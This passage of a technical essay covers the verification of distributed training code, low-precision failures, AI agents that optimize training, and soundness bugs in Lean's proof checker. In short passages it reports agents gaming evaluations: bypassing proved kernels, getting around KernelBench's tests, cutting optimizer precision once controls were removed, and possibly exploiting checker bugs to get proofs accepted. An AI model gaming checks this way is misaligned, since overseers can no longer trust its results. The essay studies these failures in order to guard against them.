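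TrainVerify treats all numbers as real numbers and gives the equations to Z3, the solver that Dirigo also uses. A whole model would be far too large for Z3, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into short stages at tensors whose pieces it can match. If $f = f'$ and $g = g'$ for all inputs, then $f(g(x)) = f'(g'(x))$, so proving that every stage is equivalent proves that the whole step is. TrainVerify can check many stages at once, assuming for each that the earlier ones are correct, and it rejects the plan if any stage fails.

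A stage can still contain millions of numbers, so TrainVerify also shrinks the tensors. Most operations compute every output with the same formula, applied to inputs at regularly spaced positions. Suppose output $i$ is computed from the input at position $ai + b$ in the original and at position $ci + d$ in the parallel version. If the positions match for $i = 0$, then $b = d$. If they also match for $i = 1$, then $a + b = c + d$, so $a = c$ and the positions match for every $i$. Tensors with two values along each dimension are therefore enough for the check. For sums, agreement on two terms extends to any number of terms by induction.

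TrainVerify looks for the smallest tensors that keep at least two entries where they matter and still allow every split in the plan. Checking time therefore barely changes when the model's hidden dimension grows from 1,024 to 16,384, though it still increases with more GPUs. Lookup tables and operations that select the top few values don't follow the regular pattern, so the team had to adapt them separately.

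| Model | GPUs in the plan | Hours to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 512 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 512 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3, 405B | 8,192 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16B | 128 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 236B | 512 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | 2,048 | 9.0 |

These checks ran on one 32-core machine with 1.34 terabytes of memory. Nine hours is long for an agent trying hundreds of plans, but short compared with a training run of several weeks.

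The team recreated 14 real bugs in plans for a small Llama model, and TrainVerify caught each within a minute. It also found new bugs in nnScaler, the framework it runs on. In one, several GPUs split a long text, but each numbered the positions in its part as if the text began there.

### What TrainVerify assumes

The single-device model has to be right, because TrainVerify uses it as the specification. The kernels and communication libraries also have to implement their definitions correctly, and kernel proofs could help establish this. Lu and colleagues rewrote 40 operators by hand in a form that Z3 accepts, and a mistake in those rewrites could hide a bug.

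TrainVerify represents the optimizer as a simple update on each GPU, so it can't detect errors inside the optimizer, such as the lost BF16 updates. It also lets users exempt deliberate approximations. For example, in models like DeepSeek-V3, where each token uses only a few "expert" subnetworks, the parallel version often restricts which machines' experts a token can reach. TrainVerify can check the plan without this restriction, but then the proof doesn't cover the restriction.

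If one step is equivalent over the real numbers and the optimizer is right, the whole run is too. Write $s_t$ for the weights and optimizer state after step $t$, and $b_t$ for the next batch and its random numbers. Each program computes

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, b_t),$$

so if both have the same $F$, $s_0$ and batches, they have the same state after any number of steps. In floating point, each step adds rounding errors, and this argument no longer holds.

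### Rewrite rules and single-step tests

Newer checkers often apply known equations to both graphs instead of asking a solver. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) describes a method called equality saturation, which collects all the equivalent forms of an expression that its rules can produce. One rule might be

$$\begin{pmatrix} A_1 & A_2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} B_1 \\ B_2 \end{pmatrix} = A_1B_1 + A_2B_2,$$

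with the right side computed on two GPUs. If the two graphs end up in the same collection, they are equivalent. If not, the leftover operations show a developer where to look, although the cause may be a missing rule and not a bug.

In *It Takes Two to Entangle*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) use rewriting to prove that the single-device model's outputs can be reconstructed from those of the distributed model. They tested their tool, Entangle, on GPT and Llama 3. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes a related checker that compares versions of a model in different frameworks and finds new rules as it works. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which a whole distributed training procedure is correct.

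Other tools run a training step and compare the values it produces, which also checks the kernels. *TTrace* (2025) compares intermediate tensors with those of a trusted run. It caught all 11 known silent bugs its developers recreated and found 3 new ones in current software.

Plumbline runs one step on the first few layers of a model and compares each group of gradients $g$ with an FP32 reference:

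$$s = \frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}.$$

A gradient eight times too large gives $s = 7$. A run fails the test if $s$ is more than four times the noise. The noise is either the difference between two identical runs or the difference between the reference in BF16 and in FP32, whichever is larger. In the cases Wen and colleagues examined, $s$ reached 3.44 times the noise in runs with no known fault, and was at least 4.35 times the noise in the faulty runs that failed. The gap is narrow, so some smaller faults probably pass.

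*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) describes a tool that ByteDance uses to find the first operation where two training runs differ by even one bit. It has diagnosed more than twenty production problems, including subtle race conditions in kernels. The comparison requires deterministic execution, because otherwise the first difference might be harmless.

### How rounding errors made FlashAttention training fail

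For over two years, people reported that training GPT-2, a small language model, in BF16 with FlashAttention could run normally for several thousand steps before the loss suddenly exploded. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced one such failure to its source. They replayed the same batches in every experiment and replaced one part of the program at a time. Using FlashAttention in only the second layer was enough to cause the failure.

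The problem was in a number $\delta$ that the backward pass needs for each token. Let $P_j$ be the token's attention weights, $V_{ji}$ the values they multiply, and $O_i = \sum_j P_jV_{ji}$ the output. Write $dO_i$ and $dP_j$ for the gradients of the loss with respect to $O_i$ and $P_j$. There are two ways to compute $\delta$, and they are equal over the real numbers:

$$\delta = \sum_i dO_i\,O_i = \sum_j P_j \sum_i dO_i\,V_{ji} = \sum_j P_j\,dP_j.$$

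FlashAttention uses the formula on the left because it is more efficient. Training failed with that formula and succeeded with the one on the right. A checker that uses exact arithmetic would accept either program as a replacement for the other.

The left formula uses $O$, which the kernel had rounded to BF16. Before rounding, the kernel multiplies each value by $e^{x_j - m}$, where $m$ is the highest attention score, and sums the results. When two scores tie for the highest, both multipliers are exactly 1, so two BF16 values enter the sum unchanged. Most values in the affected columns were negative. BF16 numbers are 1/64 apart between 2 and 4 but 1/32 apart between 4 and 8, so the sum of two values from the lower range often falls exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers. The other terms are small and mostly negative, and they push the sum just past the halfway point. In the paper's example,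 the sum is −4.70399 and the halfway point is −4.703125, so the result rounds to −4.71875.

These errors were therefore mostly negative. The gradient $dO$ tended to be negative in the same places, which made the error in $\delta$ positive. The weight update multiplied this error by nearly the same matrix at every step, so the updates kept pushing the weights in one direction until training failed.

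Suppose step $t$ adds an error $e_t$ to a weight. If the errors are independent, average zero and have typical size $\sigma$, then after $N$ steps

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^N e_t\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_{t=1}^N \mathbb{E}[e_t^2] + \sum_{s \ne t} \mathbb{E}[e_s]\,\mathbb{E}[e_t] = N\sigma^2,$$

so the total is typically about $\sigma\sqrt N$, as with the rounding errors in a long sum. If the errors instead average $b$, the total averages $Nb$. With one-millionth for both $\sigma$ and $b$:

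| Steps | Unbiased errors, typical total | Biased errors, average total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

Even a small bias eventually dominates. If $b$ is 1% of $\sigma$, the two totals are equal after 10,000 steps, and after a million steps the biased part is ten times as large. (Real training is less tidy, because later updates can correct some errors and amplify others.)

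A tolerance test ignores the sign of an error, so it can't distinguish these cases. A better test would also average the signed errors over the millions of numbers in a typical output. It would need inputs from a real training run, since random inputs rarely combine tied scores with mostly negative values.

Qiu and Yao fixed the problem by changing the number that the softmax subtracts from tied scores, so that no multiplier is exactly 1. In exact arithmetic, the softmax's output stays the same. With this fix, GPT-2 trained for 600,000 steps without failing, and a larger version trained for 100,000. They studied only this one failure in detail, so other unstable runs may have different causes.

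### Rewrites that are supposed to change the result

Some ways of speeding up training should leave the computation unchanged over the real numbers, while others change it on purpose:

| Change | Equal over the real numbers? | Evidence that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fusing several operations into one kernel | Yes | A proof, plus rounding tests |
| Splitting the work among GPUs differently | Yes | A proof, plus rounding tests |
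| Recomputing intermediate results in the backward pass to save memory | Yes | A proof or a bitwise comparison |
| Lower precision | Yes, but rounding can change what the model learns | Error bounds and training runs |
| Another data order or batch size | No | Training runs |
| Another optimizer | No | Training runs |

MLPerf, an industry benchmark for training speed, has a division that allows only programs mathematically equivalent to a reference. A new optimizer produces different weights by design, so a proof of equivalence should fail. It should instead be judged by whether the final model is as good, which is a statistical question.

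Rewritten training code is usually checked by comparing its loss curve with the original's. Even when the program is unchanged, the final loss varies with the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 for a model with 50 million parameters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.0082 for a model with 300 million parameters and much less training data. An increase of 0.005 in loss means the model gives the correct token about 0.5% less probability on average.

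If each version of the program runs $n$ times and the standard deviation is $\sigma$, the difference between the two average losses has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

A standard significance test at the 5% level would detect differences of these sizes four times out of five:

| Runs of each version | $\sigma$ = 0.0027 | $\sigma$ = 0.0082 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 0.0024 | 0.0075 |
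| 80 | 0.0012 | 0.0037 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) saves some runs by testing several changes in combination, so each run provides evidence about all of them. With a standard deviation of 0.0036 between runs, an average difference had to exceed 0.0043 to be distinguishable from noise.

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that two programs are equally good, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. A laboratory should decide in advance how much extra loss it would accept and then show that the true difference is probably smaller than that.

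Even with the same seed, the original and rewritten code may produce runs that differ nearly as much as runs with different seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites earlier findings that a tiny instability is enough to cause most of the variation between runs, and a regrouped sum could have that effect.

Even a second run is too expensive for the largest models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the noise from the last few checkpoints of a single run. However, those checkpoints share a seed and most of their training history, so they may vary less than separate runs would.

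A 1,000-step comparison would have missed the FlashAttention failure, and detecting rare failures also requires many runs. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), four training runs on deliberately corrupted data differed only in their seed, and two of them diverged. The study therefore used 20 seeds to estimate how often runs diverge. Even 20 runs have a 12% chance of missing a rewrite that makes 10% of runs diverge.

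A loss that falls normally is even weaker evidence. At least 16 of the silent faults that Wen and colleagues found occurred in runs that passed Plumbline's checks for stable training. The run with the transposed matrices also passed, although comparing its loss with a correct run's would have exposed the fault immediately.

### AI agents that speed up training

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on fixed validation data as quickly as possible, using eight H100 GPUs. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and Jiang, 2025) turns past records into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent gets the previous record's program and has to reproduce the next improvement. Agents in mid-2025 struggled even with detailed hints.

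Within a year, AI systems were setting records. *Aster* (2026) describes a system that cut the record training time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight attempts, mainly by improving the program's Triton kernels. Two other AI systems had already contributed speedups of 0.9% and 1.3%. Training took 45 minutes when the contest began.

A target loss is a convenient test because it allows any change, including a new optimizer. But a single run is weak evidence. Suppose a program's true average loss is 3.281, just above the target of 3.28, with a standard deviation of 0.0027. A single run would reach the target about 35% of the time, and if an agent tried ten such programs once each, the chance that at least one would pass is 99%. Rerunning the winning program several times with new seeds would solve this.

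Reaching a target loss also doesn't show what kind of change an agent made. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) shows an agent's edit that added both a Triton kernel and a learning-rate warm-up, which starts training with smaller updates. The kernel should leave the computation unchanged, which a proof could establish. The warm-up changes the training itself, so it needs statistical evidence. If an agent submits the two changes separately, a gain from the warm-up can't mask a mistake in the kernel.

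He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ForgeTrain*, had agents write a whole training program from scratch for one model and one type of hardware. At first, the new program has to match an established framework bit for bit, including its gradients and optimizer states. This makes debugging much easier, because any mismatch points to a particular tensor. One version that passed ran at about 80% of Megatron-LM's speed. After that, the agent may regroup sums and fuse operations as long as training quality stays the same. In all seven settings, the final programs used the hardware 4.7% to 33.2% more efficiently than the established frameworks.

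The evidence for the later stage is weaker. He and his colleagues used three of the programs for long training runs and compared the results with those from the established frameworks. For a model with a billion parameters, the final losses were 1.3227 and 1.3226, a much smaller difference than changing the random seed typically causes. But the model trained with the new program scored 4.7 points lower on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, 4.3 points lower on grade-school math, and 3.5 points higher on a programming test. The full BBH has about 6,500 questions, so the choice of questions alone would explain a difference of only about one point. The rest could be normal variation between training runs or a real defect, and one run of each program isn't enough to tell which. The team concludes that the programs are interchangeable because the average scores differ by less than a point, but a gain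 in one skill can offset a loss in another when scores are averaged.

He and colleagues keep the tests and reference data where the agent can't edit them, and a second agent looks for fabricated results. When they removed all these controls for one model, the agent sped up training by switching the optimizer from FP32 to BF16. TrainVerify's proof would still succeed after such a change, because it treats both formats as real numbers.

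## Bugs in Lean's proof checker and what else a certificate leaves to trust

An AI agent can find a proof by any method, as long as a small program then checks every step. This is the de Bruijn criterion, named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who began the Automath proof system in the late 1960s. A proof assistant that meets it writes out each proof in full, in a form simple enough that other people can write their own checkers for it. Users then have to trust a checker, but not the person or program that found the proof. LARK and Axon rely on this, since AI agents wrote their proofs and Lean checked them.

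In the summer of 2026, people used AI systems to search for bugs in Lean's proof checker. They found several that let it accept a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can't be true. Every other statement follows from `False`, so anyone with such a proof could certify any GPU kernel as correct.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what was wrong with it. (Lean's developers call the proof checker the "kernel".)

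Types in Lean can take parameters, as in "list of numbers", and one type can be nested inside another. To process a nested type, the checker builds a helper type. If none of the inner type's data used a parameter, the helper type omitted it, and the checker never examined the expression supplied for it. In Kumar's proof, that expression was invalid.

Ordinary proofs don't trigger this bug, because Lean's front end examines the expression before it reaches the checker. But a Lean file can also contain programs that send definitions straight to the checker. De Moura rejects banning such programs, since an attacker could edit the stored proof files anyway, so the checker has to be safe whatever it receives.

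The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda did examine the expression, but accepted it because of an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official checker because it had copied that part of the code. Two independent checkers give good protection against accidents, because unrelated bugs rarely coincide, but less protection against a search, which can look for a proof that exploits a bug in each.

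Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then searched Lean's checker with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. Lean's release notes of 10 August list two bugs that also got past comparator, the tool its developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest. Further bugs followed, and Lean fixed these three on 21 August:

| Mistake in the official checker | Consequence | Did nanoda catch it? |
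|---|---|---|
| It could fail to recognize that a type was a proposition | Proofs could reveal data that Lean requires them to hide | No |
| Its answers about equality depended on earlier questions | Two parts of one definition could disagree | Yes |
| A 32-bit counter could overflow | The checker could use memory it had already freed | Yes |

The first is dangerous because Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. One can prove that a whole number exists by giving either 0 or 1. If a program could extract the number from the proof, these two equal proofs would have to give equal numbers, so 0 would equal 1.

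The second bug came from a test that never accepted unequal expressions as equal but sometimes missed a real equality. It might confirm that a = b and b = c, yet fail to confirm that a = c. The checker grouped expressions it had found equal, so once it had confirmed the first two equalities, it accepted a = c, which it had previously rejected. Accepting a = c was correct, but an OpenAI agent was able to use the change to produce two different proofs of `False`. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) on 3 December reports, with some uncertainty, that Lean's latest test version has an equality check without this gap.

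De Moura's postmortem and the release notes mention no accepted theorem that depended on any of these bugs. The known exploits were built to attack the checker, and ordinary mathematics is unlikely to contain one by accident. But an agent rewarded for every accepted proof could find an exploit during its search without anyone intending it, much as kernel-writing agents found ways around KernelBench's tests.

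### Checkers with proofs of their own

In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) described a new command added in response, `lake check`. It exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox that isolates the check from the rest of the computer. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs four other checkers and a version of the official one that stops when it detects memory corruption.

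Rechecking outside the original program helps because the software around Lean's proof checker also has bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in how Lean splits text that makes a nonsense proof appear on screen as checked. The company found the bug while experimenting with GPT-5.6 and notes that the proof checker itself wasn't at fault.

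One of the four added checkers, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof in Lean, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. The proof shows that, for every collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts, one can interpret all the types as sets and each proof as a member of the matching set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it.

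This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking method, including kinds nobody has thought of. Con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds. That check is stronger evidence that the summer's bugs hadn't corrupted Mathlib than the lack of reported cases is.

The theorem still rests on several assumptions:

- **The official checker.** It checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug there could have let a wrong proof through.
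- **Set theory.** By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The proof therefore assumes that a form of set theory is consistent. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that translating type theories like Lean's into set theory takes extra axioms about inaccessible cardinals, which are extremely large infinite sets. Few mathematicians expect a contradiction there.
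- **Lean's compiler and runtime.** They turn con-leche into a running program, and no proof covers them. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes a buffer overflow in the runtime, which random tests of a verified compression program exposed.

To reduce the last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the Rust version, con-ron, refines con-leche's checking method. A wrong proof that exploits a bug in Lean's runtime would also have to exploit one in Rust's to pass both checkers.

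De Moura warns that external checkers don't yet scale to the largest mathematical projects, some of which exceed ten million lines. GPU kernel proofs, such as those by Koska and colleagues, are much smaller, so a laboratory could run every available checker on each one.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

No checker can detect that a theorem is about the wrong thing. Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, demonstrates this with small Lean files, including these three:

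| What the theorem appears to prove | What makes it true |
|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 5 | The file redefines the plus sign so that it adds an extra 1 |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | The numbers belong to a system whose only number is 0 |
| 1 is prime | The file's definition of "prime" leaves out the requirement that the number be at least 2 |

The official checker and nanoda correctly accept all three because the proofs are valid. A reader has to check the definitions to notice the problem.

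The same can happen with a GPU kernel. If the Lean definition of matrix multiplication leaves out the last product in each sum, a kernel with the same mistake passes and a correct kernel fails. An impossible precondition, such as requiring inputs to be both positive and negative, is worse because no inputs meet it, so the theorem holds for every kernel.

Lean 4.33 has two equals signs for floating-point numbers, and the choice between them affects what a theorem proves. `=` compares bits, so it distinguishes 0.0 from −0.0 and counts a NaN as equal to itself. `==` follows the floating-point standard, which treats the two zeros as equal and NaN as different from everything, including itself. Rewriting x + 0.0 as x would be correct under `==` for every x except NaN. Under `=` it would also fail for −0.0, because −0.0 + 0.0 is 0.0.

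Mismatches between a claim and its formal theorem are fairly common in mathematics. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its AI-generated results in October 2026, and Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) estimates that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code did. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports an audit of 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six checkers accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

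Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that translating written mathematics into Lean faithfully is harder than any problem a computer can solve, because the text can be ambiguous. They also show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't follow the written proof, though this doesn't settle whether the Lean theorem is true. Ambiguity is less worrying for kernels because their references are usually programs, so an engineer can test the Lean version against the PyTorch function, as LARK's team did.

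A reviewer can also prove simple facts about the specification, such as that softmax outputs add up to 1, and confirm that it rejects kernels with known mistakes. It helps if the agent that writes the kernel cannot influence the specification.

People also have to check that the proof uses the specification. Symbolic Software (2026) found an error in the formal specification of libcrux, a verified cryptography library. The error had been there since the file's first version in August 2024. A proof that the program matched the specification should have exposed it, but the developers had told their tool to accept that part without a proof, while the project's status page listed it as verified.

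### From the PTX model to the chip

A correct theorem about PTX describes a real GPU only if the model of PTX is right. Such models do contain errors. LARK's model, for example, defined the exponential instruction incorrectly. Testing on random numbers revealed that error, but random tests are worse at finding errors in special cases. A random FP32 bit pattern is −0.0 only about once in 4.3 billion tries. But an instruction with a single FP32 input has only 4.3 billion possible inputs, so a billion tests a second would cover them all in about four seconds. Instructions with two or three inputs need hand-picked special values. Testing one instruction at a time also can't confirm the rules for how one thread's writes become visible to others.

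NVIDIA's assembler has also produced wrong machine code. XLA, Google's compiler for AI programs, warns users that assembler versions older than 11.1 miscompile XLA's code and can cause incorrect results. Even an assembler without bugs can change rounding, because NVIDIA's PTX manual allows it to fuse a multiplication and an addition, as Axon's optimizer does, unless the code names a rounding mode. A proof of identical FP32 results would have to require the code to name one.

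Translation validation could in principle cover this step, but NVIDIA publishes little more than the names of its machine instructions, so outsiders would first have to work out what each instruction does. For now, engineers can record which assembler version they tested and rerun the numerical tests on the compiled kernel after every upgrade.

Tensor cores need a similar reconstruction. Because they cut off extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest number, their errors can be twice as large at the same precision. An error bound proved for round-to-nearest may therefore be too small for the chip. The simulator by Badash and colleagues could help check whether a proof uses the right rounding rule, at least for the chips it covers.

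The host program, which runs on the CPU and launches the kernel, has to supply the right data and call the certified code. Both have gone wrong: Plumbline found transposed weight matrices, and Martínez and Sorensen's agents sometimes bypassed the proved kernel. A small wrapper can check the shapes, number formats and memory addresses before each launch, and call the reference if any of them violates the theorem's conditions. It can't detect a transposed square matrix, because the shape is still right, so the code that loads the weights needs its own tests.

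Finally, a chip can calculate wrongly without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 and attributed six to this cause. That count excludes any cases it didn't notice. Running a deterministic kernel again on another GPU of the same model and comparing the outputs bit for bit exposes most of these faults, but it doubles the computation.

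Matrix multiplication has a cheaper check, due to the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds. To test whether $C = AB$, pick a random vector $r$ and compare

$$A(Br) \quad\text{with}\quad Cr.$$

This check takes three matrix-vector multiplications, which for 4,096 × 4,096 matrices is about 0.07% of the arithmetic in the original multiplication. In exact arithmetic, a wrong $C$ almost never passes. With rounding, the two sides differ slightly even when the chip is working properly, so the check needs a tolerance and can miss a small enough fault.

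Much of this trusted base is the same for every kernel, so the cost of reviewing it can be shared:

| What has to be right | When someone has to check it |
|---|---|
| The proof checker | Once for all kernels, and after each change to the checker |
| The model of PTX | Once for all kernels, with additions for new instructions |
| The tensor cores' rounding rules | Once for each GPU model |
| The assembler | For each version, with tests of each compiled kernel |
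| The formal reference, preconditions and tolerance | Once for each operation |
| The host program | Wherever a program launches the kernel |
| The hardware | Throughout its use |
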